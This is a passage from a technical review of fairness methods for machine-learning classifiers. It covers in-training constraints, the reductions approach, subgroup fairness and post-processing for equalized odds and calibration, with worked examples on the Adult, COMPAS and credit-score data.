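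SearchFair, their solution to this problem, keeps a smooth penalty but uses the true gap to set its weight. The model favours one group when there is no penalty and the other when the penalty is large enough. Under mild conditions the true gap changes continuously in between, so some weight must bring it to zero. SearchFair finds that weight by repeatedly halving the interval, retraining and measuring the true gap each time. On the photographs, the flexible model's gap fell to 0.01 while its error rose from 15% to 17%. Of the methods they compared, only one that handles the non-convex constraint directly did about as well. On Adult, SearchFair also ended up close to always predicting "no", so the measured gap should always be reported with the error.

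A simpler fix is to keep the stand-in and choose the model's other settings by the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues found that this helped on most datasets but failed for the linear model on the photographs. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found a similar lower limit on the gap when predicting quantities instead of classes. Past some point, tightening the constraint in its convex version of the problem no longer changed the model, but a search that adjusted the weights one at a time found models with smaller gaps.

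A stand-in that uses the decisions themselves can be exact, since the covariance between group and decision is z̄(1 − z̄) times the true gap, but it brings back the jumps. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) shows this trade-off in a related task, sorting people into clusters with a similar mix of groups in each. Its covariance matches the gap exactly, but versions that assigned each person wholly to one cluster often failed to reduce the gap. Allowing partial membership during training brought the gap close to zero.

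### The reduction, a game played with prices

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that measures the actual rates after each round of training instead of using a stand-in for the gap. The method doesn't need the gradient of those rates, only a training procedure that accepts a different weight for each example, as standard software for logistic regression and decision trees does. It is called a reduction because it turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones.

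For demographic parity, each group gets two constraints. Its rate of positive decisions may exceed the overall rate by at most ε, and may fall short of it by at most ε. (This differs slightly from a limit on the gap between groups. If one group is a third of the population and the other two thirds, ε = 0.05 permits a gap of 7.5 points.) Each constraint k has a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which acts as a price per unit of violation. Adding the priced violations to the error gives the Lagrangian:

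L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(Q) − ε)

Here vₖ(Q) is the amount that constraint k limits, such as the women's rate minus the overall rate. Q is a mixture of classifiers, which makes each decision by drawing one of them at random. One player in the game chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses the prices to make L large. The game runs as follows:

1. The price player starts with equal prices. Each group's "too high" and "too low" prices cancel out, so the first classifier is the ordinary unconstrained one.
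2. The classifier player trains the classifier that minimises L at the current prices.
3. The price player measures how far the new classifier violates each constraint and adds η(vₖ − ε) to a running total θₖ, where η is a step size. The new price is λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). A constraint that stays violated quickly takes up most of the total price, which can never exceed B.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could improve its position by more than a small amount ν. The result is an equal mixture of all the classifiers trained so far.

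The number of rounds needed may grow with the square of B/ν, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

Mixing classifiers makes the problem solvable. Suppose one classifier has an error of 14% and a gap of 16 points, another has an error of 18% and no gap, and the limit is 4 points. There may be no single classifier in the family with a gap of exactly 4 points, but using the first for a quarter of decisions and the second for the rest gives that gap, with an error of 17%. Errors and rates both average across a mixture, so the set of achievable combinations is convex, and the two players' penalties and classifiers can reach an equilibrium.

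### How prices turn into thresholds

In step 2, minimising L means training on a separate cost for each possible decision about each person. For demographic parity, Agarwal and colleagues derive these costs:

cost of "no" = 1 if Y = 1, otherwise 0

cost of "yes" = (1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0) + λ_A/p_A − Σₐ λₐ

Here p_A is the share of the data in the person's group. Each λₐ is the penalty for group a's rate being too high minus the penalty for its being too low, so it can be negative.

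Suppose women are a third of the data and men two thirds, as in Adult, and the women's rate is too low. After some rounds the multipliers might be −0.05 for women and +0.05 for men. Their sum is zero, so the adjustment to a "yes" is −0.05 ÷ 1/3 = −0.15 for women and 0.05 ÷ 2/3 = +0.075 for men. A "yes" becomes 0.15 cheaper for a woman and 0.075 dearer for a man. The training procedure needs only one weight per person, the difference between the two costs:

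| | Cost of "no" | Cost of "yes" | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women earning over $50,000 | 1 | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| Women earning less | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Men earning less | 0 | 1.075 | 1.075 |

Missing a high-earning woman now carries a larger penalty than missing a high-earning man. If an adjustment is above 1 or below -1, the wrong answer carries a smaller penalty than the right one for some people, and the procedure trains on a flipped label for them.

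These costs also determine the best cut-off. If a person has a positive label with probability s and the adjustment is δ, a "no" has an expected cost of s and a "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − s + δ. "Yes" therefore has the lower expected cost when s is above (1 + δ)/2. The cut-off is 0.5 without an adjustment. In the example, it is 0.425 for women and 0.5375 for men.

A constrained model that takes the group as an input, and is flexible enough to estimate s well, therefore amounts to an unconstrained model with group-specific thresholds. The same holds for equalized odds, except that the adjustment also depends on the true label. It is δ₁ for people in the group whose true label is positive and δ₀ for those whose label is negative, and the threshold becomes (1 + δ₀)/(2 + δ₀ − δ₁).

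In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved that the most accurate way to meet a demographic parity limit, set on either the difference or the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, is to apply a separate threshold to each group. Changing the decisions closest to the threshold narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. This means accepting the highest-scoring rejected members of one group and rejecting the lowest-scoring accepted members of the other.

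### The comparison on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets. In one, the task was to predict whether each of 20,649 law students would pass the bar exam, and in the other, whether each of 60,420 people from the Dutch census had a prestigious occupation. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. On Adult, they also ran an experiment with four groups defined by sex and race together.

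"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compares its reduction with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and with two older methods that alter the training data. Reweighting weights the examples so that group and label are statistically independent. Relabelling flips the labels of people near the decision boundary and retrains the model. These two older methods apply only to demographic parity.

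Nearly every method removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, and error rose most in relative terms on the Dutch data. The reduction approach generally matched or beat the others. Another method often beat relabelling on both error and gap, and reweighting often left a substantial gap. Post-processing brought the gap close to zero but sometimes had a higher error than the reduction approach at a similar gap.

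An advantage of the reduction is that the finished model does not need group membership as an input. Agarwal and colleagues left this important case untested because they included group membership as a feature in every model, to make the comparison with post-processing even. Their results therefore describe models that could apply different thresholds to different groups.

### What a model does when it cannot see the group

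Developers often withhold group membership from the model at decision time for legal reasons. US employment law restricts decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic (disparate treatment) and neutral practices that harm one group without justification (disparate impact). Zafar and colleagues designed their constraint to avoid both by using group membership during training but not when making decisions.

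A group-blind model cannot apply −0.15 to women and +0.075 to men, so under the cost formula its best choice is to average the two adjustments, weighted by how likely the person is to be a woman given their features. Someone with a 90% chance of being a woman gets an adjustment of −0.1275 and a cut-off of 0.436, while someone with a 10% chance gets a cut-off of 0.526. A man with typically female features therefore gets a lower cut-off than a woman with typically male features.

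Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience while women averaged 5. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, but women had longer hair on average. Zafar and colleagues' constraint nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It changed the decision from hire to reject for several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and from reject to hire for several less experienced men with long hair.

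Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 applicants whom the constrained model newly rejected were women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes the incentive this creates, since such a model favours applicants to fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants to male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including women.

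The group-blind constraint was also less effective. Lipton and colleagues compared the ratio of the two groups' positive rates under three approaches, where 100% is parity:

| Data | No constraint | Group-blind constraint | Group thresholds at the constrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
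| Employee turnover | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On the credit card data, the constraint also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. Part of this is due to the weakness of the covariance stand-in, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, and a better algorithm would narrow the difference. Zafar and colleagues had themselves come much closer to parity on Adult, so data preparation and settings probably matter too. But by the theorem, no group-blind method can be more accurate than group-specific thresholds at the same rates of positive decisions.

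The theorem assumes that the developer knows everyone's true probability of a positive label, which may not be possible to estimate from small or unrepresentative data. It also doesn't settle the legal question. Lipton and colleagues think that if the other features fully reveal the group, a model that reconstructs it should be no less suspect than one that uses it openly. A developer who must hide the group can at least count how many members of the disadvantaged group lose a positive decision, or use individual limits like Zafar and colleagues' to prevent such losses.

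### Decisions drawn at random

The reduction relies on a mixture that draws a model at random for each decision, so two people with identical records can get different answers, and a rejected applicant who reapplies on the same facts might succeed. The mixture also keeps the gap within its limit only on average over the draws. *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that one mixture often used accurate but less fair models and rarely used fair but inaccurate ones, so most people were subject to a model that would have failed the fairness test on its own.

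Agarwal and colleagues address this by picking a single classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the women's adjustment determines the men's, because the adjustments weighted by group size must sum to zero. A developer can therefore try a range of values for one number, train a classifier for each, and keep the one with the best balance of error and gap. This grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on training data but performed very similarly on test data. It becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Four groups require a search over three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

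### Subgroups that nobody named

A constraint protects only the groups that the developer lists. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that approves all black men and all white women but nobody else. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes while rejecting every black woman and every white man.

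Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the number can double with each added attribute. Protecting every conceivable subgroup is impossible, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, and any imperfect model is unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues settle on a large but structured family, such as all groups that a weighted sum of protected attributes can pick out. For false positive rates, they require that for every subgroup in the family

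(share of all people who are in the subgroup and truly negative) × |subgroup's FPR − overall FPR| ≤ γ

They proved that finding the subgroup with the worst violation is as hard as finding the best-fitting rule in data that no rule fits perfectly, a learning problem for which no fast method works in every case. But ordinary approximations such as linear regression often work well. Their algorithm extends the reduction's game by replacing the price player with an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor searches for the subgroup that the current mixture treats worst, and a Learner trains a new classifier that balances error against unfairness to all the subgroups found so far.

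*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) shows that the problem can arise without anyone contriving it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues used the reduction to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately on four datasets. When they audited the resulting models, they often found substantial unfairness to subgroups. Training against the Auditor removed much of it, with a mild loss of accuracy.

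The experiments used small datasets of 396 to 2,053 examples and measured everything on the training data, so they show that the problem exists but not that the fix works on new data. The definition also gives small subgroups little protection. With γ = 0.005, a subgroup whose truly negative members make up 10% of the population can have a false positive rate at most 5 points from the overall rate. If they make up 1%, the permitted difference is 50 points. Some loosening for very small groups is hard to avoid, because their rates are too uncertain to constrain tightly. Zafar and colleagues had the same trouble on the Adult dataset with the racial category "Other", which covered 0.8% of people and never reached parity.

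### More classes and more definitions

The original reduction handles yes-or-no decisions and usually one definition of fairness at a time. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend it to decisions with several possible outcomes, such as a grade or a wage band. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to receive each outcome at the same rate, so nobody has to decide which outcome counts as positive. Equalized odds requires the same among people with the same true label. With five outcomes and two groups, demographic parity becomes 20 inequalities and equalized odds becomes 100, and the method can penalize violations of both sets together.

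They tested the method against six others on seven datasets with several outcomes and three with two outcomes. It improved fairness by up to 92% and outperformed the existing methods overall. But combining fairness definitions does not remove the conflicts between them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty when the constraints contradict each other. When base rates differ between groups, a developer who wants both demographic parity and equalized odds has to allow some violation of at least one.

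The reduction cannot enforce calibration or equal precision across groups. It requires the set of people each rate covers to be fixed in advance, such as all women or all men whose true label is negative. Precision is measured over the people for whom the model predicts "yes", and that set can change whenever the model changes. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) offers a separate algorithm for definitions of this kind, including equal precision.

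Two open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, now include the reduction, and AIF360 also includes the subgroup method. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) caution in *BiMi Sheets* that methods designed for yes-or-no decisions do worse than those designed for scores when evaluated on scores. A lender that uses a model's scores to set interest rates, or later moves its approval threshold, may therefore find gaps that the original constraint did not limit.

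## Post-processing that changes decisions after the model is trained

After ordinary training, developers can also directly set the group-specific thresholds that a fairness constraint produces indirectly. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for equalized odds and equal opportunity.

### Decisions that depend on the score, the group and chance

Hardt and colleagues call a corrected decision a derived predictor, which may depend only on the model's output, the person's group and a random draw. Two people in the same group with the same output therefore have the same chance of a positive decision, even if their records differ in other ways.

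The developer needs labelled data to choose the rule, but only in aggregate. With yes-or-no decisions and two groups, eight counts are enough, one for each combination of group, true label and decision. A bank could supply those counts without sharing individual records.

Suppose the model gives only a "yes" or a "no". For each group, the developer picks the chance that a "yes" stays a "yes" and the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes". There are four extreme choices:

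| Rule for the group | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the model's decisions | FPR | TPR |
| Reverse every decision | 1 − FPR | 1 − TPR |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 |

On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the four rules give the corners of a parallelogram. The other choices are mixtures of these rules, so the rates achievable for the group are exactly the points inside the parallelogram or on its edge.

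Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where their regions overlap. There is always some overlap, because both regions contain "reject everyone" and "accept everyone". The developer wants the point in the overlap with the lowest loss from errors. Standard software can find it almost instantly by solving a linear program with four unknowns, two probabilities per group. Equal opportunity only requires the two groups' points to be at the same height.

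### A worked example on the Adult data

Before correction, the income model of Zhang and colleagues had a false positive rate of 0.025 and a true positive rate of 0.551 for women, and 0.092 and 0.633 for men. Each group's pair of rates lies outside the region that post-processing can reach for the other group, so equalized odds requires changing decisions for both groups.

The best shared point is where the upper edges of the regions cross. The men's edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.092, 0.633), and the women's from (0.025, 0.551) to (1, 1):

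men: TPR = 6.91 × FPR

women: TPR = 0.539 + 0.461 × FPR

The lines meet at a false positive rate of 0.084 and a true positive rate of 0.578. Men reach that point if the developer turns a random 8.7% of their positive predictions negative, because 0.0837 is 91.3% of 0.0917. Women reach it if a random 6.0% of their negative predictions become positive, because (0.0837 − 0.0248) ÷ (1 − 0.0248) = 0.060. Averaged over the random draws, the results are:

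| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly predicted to be high earners | 120 (2.5%) | 404 (8.4%) | 697 (9.2%) | 636 (8.4%) |
| High earners correctly identified | 325 (55.1%) | 341 (57.8%) | 2,062 (63.3%) | 1,882 (57.8%) |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 73% | 46% | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 83.6%. The model now misses 180 more high-earning men. Of the 300 women whose predictions become positive, 16 are high earners and the other 284 earn less than $50,000.

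Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less, but on these decisions it equalizes the groups only by making men's results worse. The most accurate solution leaves women's predictions unchanged and switches 13% of men's positive predictions to negative, for an accuracy of 84.9%. Raising women's true positive rate would reduce accuracy more, because switching randomly chosen women from low earner to high earner would misclassify about 18 actual low earners for every high earner it corrected.

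For illustration, this example fits the correction to the test data, so the gap closes exactly on average. A developer would fit it on separate data, and the gap would then close only approximately. The example also uses only hard decisions, so a man with a score of 0.99 is as likely to lose his positive prediction as a man with 0.51. With access to the scores, the developer could change the borderline cases instead and lose less accuracy.

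### Thresholds on a score, and why some must be random

Each group has its own ROC curve, which traces the group's false and true positive rates from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as the threshold on the score falls.

For equal opportunity, the developer chooses a true positive rate and finds the threshold that gives that rate on each group's ROC curve. If the scores are continuous, each curve includes every true positive rate, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss is a convex function of the chosen rate, so the best rate is easy to find.

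Equalized odds also requires both groups to have the same false positive rate. Their ROC curves may meet only at the ends, or at a point with a poor trade-off between true and false positives. If the score predicts one group better, that group's curve lies above the other's, and matching the rates means moving that group to a point below its curve, which no single threshold can reach.

Choosing at random between two thresholds can give the better-predicted group the same error rates as the worse-predicted group. Suppose that in the better-predicted group a threshold of 0.7 gives false and true positive rates of (0.05, 0.50), and a threshold of 0.4 gives (0.25, 0.80). Using each threshold for a random half of the decisions gives (0.15, 0.65), although a single threshold in between might have given (0.15, 0.72). People who score above 0.7 always get a positive decision, people below 0.4 never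 do, and a coin toss decides for everyone in between. Equalized odds therefore limits every group to the accuracy of the group that the score predicts worst.

The randomness can surprise developers. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the Fairlearn toolkit's version of this method. Identical runs gave different results, even with the random seeds of the underlying models fixed, because the tool draws its own random numbers when it makes predictions. Setting that seed too made the runs repeatable, but a random draw still decides the result for people between the two thresholds.

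Allowing a small gap between groups' error rates can remove the need to randomize decisions. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a linear program for approximate equalized odds. In the paper's illustration, letting the rates differ by up to 5 percentage points allowed every group to operate on its own ROC curve without random decisions.

Adjusting thresholds can also widen a gap that was small to begin with. Narla ran the tool on eight prediction tasks, including lending, health care and education, with two or three models for each. It reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. The tool also reduced the gap in the other five large-gap cases when Narla either left very small groups out of the measurement or fitted the thresholds on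 held-out data. There are few cases, and two of the eight tasks use the same law school data, so these results are only a rough guide. Still, a developer should measure the gap before deciding whether to correct it. Thresholds also need resetting if the groups' base rates change, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes a procedure for this.

### What each definition cost a lender

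Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, with four groups (Asian, black, Hispanic and white). A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

They imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 18% chance of such a default, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Profit is highest if each group has its own threshold, set where 82% of its members repay. The alternatives earned these shares of that maximum:

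| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the profit-maximising thresholds and the single threshold, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than others who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed the imbalance. The thresholds for equal opportunity lay between these extremes and reduced profit by less than a quarter as much as those for demographic parity.

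Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the score was most accurate for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions for small groups. Without a constraint, a lender has little reason to do so, because the group's creditworthy members bear the consequences by going without loans. With equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by collecting better data. The profit figures depend on the assumed break-even point and on counting a missed payment on any account as a default, although the chance of default on an individual new loan at a score of 620 was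 only about 2%. They also come from the same distributions that were used to set the thresholds, so they do not show how the rules would perform on new applicants.

### When correcting afterwards is as good as any method

Post-processing uses only a person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues proved that it still does as well as methods that use all the features if the score is perfect, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive label given everything known about the person, including their group.

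The proof starts with any fair classifier that uses all the features. It defines a new rule that gives a person with score r in group a the decision the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with the same score and group. This rule uses only score, group and chance. It has the same error rates as the original classifier in each group, because two people with the same perfect score have the same probability of a positive label. So every fair classifier has an equally accurate and equally fair derived predictor.

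An approximate version of the theorem covers real scores, which are imperfect. For each group, true label and threshold, the actual score and the perfect score each place some share of people above the threshold. If the largest difference between these two shares is d, the expected loss of the best corrected rule is at most 2√2 × d above that of the best possible fair rule. With d = 0.02, the bound allows up to 5.7 percentage points of extra error. Neither result guarantees that the corrected rule will be accurate, since the best possible fair rule may be inaccurate.

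The method also cannot identify where a gap came from. Hardt and colleagues described two situations with the same statistical relationships between score, group and label. In one, the best score combines a relevant record, such as driving history, with a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, which determines repayment but differs between groups. Post-processing makes the same correction in both, but in the first it removes profiling by group and in the second it compensates one group for being poorer. Because the statistics are identical, deciding which situation applies takes knowledge of the subject.

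### When correcting afterwards fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where post-processing reduces accuracy to chance, even though an accurate and fair predictor exists. Suppose half of all people have a positive label. Group membership predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and another feature predicts it correctly 80% of the time in both groups. A model trained only to minimise errors uses group membership alone and is 90% accurate. Because its decisions carry no other information, the corrected rule can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, which makes it right half the time. A model that used the other feature instead would have satisfied equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

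The failure comes from keeping only the decision. In the same example, the true probabilities of a positive label are:

| | Other feature positive | Other feature negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group that usually has a positive label | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group that usually has a negative label | 0.31 | 0.03 |

If a model reports these probabilities, post-processing can fully correct its decisions. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second make the decision match the other feature exactly. A vendor that supplies only a "yes" or "no" may therefore have discarded the probabilities needed for this correction.

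Using the model's probabilities does not help if the model had to leave out the useful feature. Woodworth and colleagues also considered a linear model that can use only a few features. If it can use only one, training selects group membership because it is the better predictor, and post-processing cannot recover the feature that was left out. They proposed splitting the data, training with an approximate fairness constraint on one part, and using the other part to correct the remaining gap.

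Cruz and Hardt found no such failures in the real tabular datasets they tested, and suggest that the gradient boosting scores were already close to perfect. The counterexamples matter most for small or heavily simplified models.

### Changing only the uncertain cases

Reject-option classification, a simpler form of post-processing, changes predictions near the decision boundary (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026, *CAFP*). The developer defines a band of uncertain scores, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Within this band, members of the disadvantaged group get a positive decision and members of the other group get a negative one. Decisions outside the band don't change.

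This is the same as giving the groups thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The band has only one width to tune, but it shifts both thresholds by the same amount. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity shifts the smaller group's threshold further, as in the earlier example where the women's cut-off moved twice as far as the men's. A symmetric band is therefore ideal only for groups of equal size. The method is also not guaranteed in general to achieve equalized odds, because a single width usually cannot equalize two error rates.

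### Keeping the scores calibrated

Corrections for equalized odds usually break calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far error rates can be equalized if the scores must stay calibrated.

Generalised error rates are calculated from the scores themselves. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of truly negative people, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among truly positive people. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when scores are calibrated, a group's base rate fixes the relation between these two rates. When base rates differ between groups, a developer can therefore equalise one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two, but not both rates unless prediction is perfect.

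The correction works by withholding information. For a randomly chosen share α of the better-served group, it replaces the score with the group's base rate. The group stays calibrated, but its error rate rises. To match the other group,

α = (other group's rate − this group's rate) ÷ (rate if everyone got the base rate − this group's rate)

Suppose men have a base rate of 30% and a generalised false negative rate of 0.40, while women have 11% and 0.50. Giving every man a score of 0.30 would raise the men's false negative rate to 0.70, an increase of 0.30. Matching the women's rate takes an increase of only 0.10, so a third of men lose their individual score (α = 0.10/0.30). This equalises the false negative rates but widens the gap in generalised false positive rates from 11 percentage points to 15.

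Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method can do better unless the original scores improve. Levelling down is therefore unavoidable here. They tried the correction on three datasets:

- On Adult, it equalised false negative rates between men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates.
- On heart disease records for 906 adults, it equalised a cost that counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The costs for middle-aged and older adults were already close, so little had to change.
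- On COMPAS, it was impossible. Matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate.

They concluded that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may often be better than pursuing a weakened form of both. For COMPAS, they recommended better data or features for the group with the larger errors.

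### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Calibration for a whole group is a weak protection. A lender could score every resident of a poor neighbourhood at the neighbourhood's average chance of repayment. The scores would be calibrated, but the lender would still refuse even the residents most likely to repay.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and a developer might include every group that a combination of four features can define. The correction starts from any existing score and repeats two steps:

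1. Search for a group whose members with similar scores have a noticeably different rate of positive labels from the one predicted.
2. Shift those members' scores by the difference.

For example, if 40% of young self-employed women with a score of 0.3 repay, post-processing raises their scores to 0.4. This may disturb an earlier correction for an overlapping group, but the corrections must eventually end. Each one reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by w × Δ², where w is the share of the population affected and Δ is the average error for those people, and this distance cannot fall below zero.

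Multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, measured by squared distance, for the same reason. Finding the groups is harder. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it is in general as difficult as a learning problem with no known fast solution. Kearns and colleagues' search for the worst-treated subgroup is similarly difficult. Because each search for a group also reuses data that shaped earlier corrections, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy, which limits what results reveal about individual records, to keep the corrections valid for new people.

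Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another. It rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first city and 2 out of 10 in the second, so the forecasts are as good as they could be. But even on dry days, the forecast is 80% in the first city and 20% in the second, which violates equalized odds. They argue that such differences are not necessarily discrimination when the outcome is uncertain. Multicalibration suits a developer who wants to remove errors that the data can reveal, but it cannot correct labels that recorded one group's outcomes wrongly.

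### Correcting decisions without knowing the group

Most post-processing methods need each person's group membership at decision time, as a table of earlier work in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) shows. That paper and *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) both propose corrections that don't need this information. The method in *Controlled Model Debiasing* also aims to change the original model's output as little as possible.

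The obvious workaround of guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally fails to achieve fairness, according to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), which deals with predicting quantities under demographic parity. A wrong guess gives someone the other group's correction, and wrong guesses are most common among people whose features are unusual for their group.

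A better approach, as with group-blind constraints, is to weight each group's adjustment by the person's probability of belonging to it. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derived the most accurate rule of this kind. For equal opportunity, it gives a positive decision if

s(x) > 0.5 + Σ w_g × q_g(x)/q_g

Here s(x) is the estimated probability that a person with features x has a positive label. Similarly, q_g(x) is the estimated probability that they belong to group g and have a positive label, and q_g is the share of the population for whom both are true. The developer chooses one weight w_g for each group, and a negative weight lowers the cut-off for people likely to belong to that group.

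On Adult, q is about 0.036 for women and 0.20 for men. Suppose the weights are −0.01 for women and +0.01 for men, and a person has a score of 0.45. If 80% of high earners with the same features are women, the cut-off is 0.405 and the decision is positive. Lowering that share to 20% raises the cut-off to 0.493, which makes the decision negative.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on Adult and COMPAS, with groups defined by sex, race or both. In most cases it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reduction and another post-processing method, especially when none of the methods could use group membership. Hiding the group worsened this trade-off more on COMPAS than on Adult, probably because COMPAS is smaller, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate. A version that applied the same adjustments during training often did better than the post-processing version,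 mostly on COMPAS.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OptFair, which extends this approach to decisions with more than two outcomes. OptFair gives each outcome i an adjusted score βᵢ and chooses that outcome with a probability proportional to exp(βᵢ/τ). The smaller τ is, the more often it chooses the outcome with the highest score. This smoothing makes the search for the best adjustments a convex problem. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The drawback is that decisions are random again, though only slightly when τ is small.

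These probability-based methods still need group labels for the data used to fit them. For models that take the group as an input, Arévalo and Oliva propose a simpler correction that avoids this requirement. They run the model twice for each person, once with each possible group, and average the two scores. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with three kinds of model, this reduced the demographic parity gap by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original.

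Even in the best case, most of the gap remained, because averaging removes only the group's direct influence. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial dataset, for example, averaging would cancel the model's weight on the group but not its weight on the correlated measurement, so the group with higher measurements would still get higher scores.

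## How the three techniques compare in accuracy, cost and who bears the loss

### An error floor under demographic parity

When two groups have different base rates, demographic parity limits how accurate a model can be, whichever technique the developer uses. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

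The proof is short. In any group, false positives push the rate of positive decisions above the base rate and false negatives push it below. The difference between the two therefore cannot exceed the group's error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same rate of positive decisions, q. With base rates p₁ and p₂,

error₁ ≥ |q − p₁| and error₂ ≥ |q − p₂|

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

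The two groups in the Adult test data have base rates of 30.0% and 10.9%, so their error rates under any model that satisfies parity must sum to at least 19.1 percentage points, and at least one group must have an error rate above 9.5%. If the developer allows a gap, the minimum sum falls by the size of that gap.

The theorem doesn't determine which group has the errors, but minimising overall error puts them on the smaller group. Suppose a model could predict everyone's income perfectly but had to reach parity. It could raise women's rate of positive predictions to 30.0%, which would make it wrong about 19.1% of women. Women are a third of the test set, so the overall error would be 6.4%. Lowering men's rate to 10.9% instead would give an overall error of 12.7%. The smaller group's errors here would be undeserved approvals, but they would be undeserved rejections if that group had the higher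 base rate.

Real models often have error rates well above the floor. Before correction, Zhang and colleagues' income model had error rates of 17.4% for men and 7.1% for women, which sum to 24.5 points. The theorem alone does not imply that this model must lose accuracy to reach parity. The floor matters more as predictions improve.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on Adult with an adversary that read its last hidden layer. They increased the weight on the adversary in steps:

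| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
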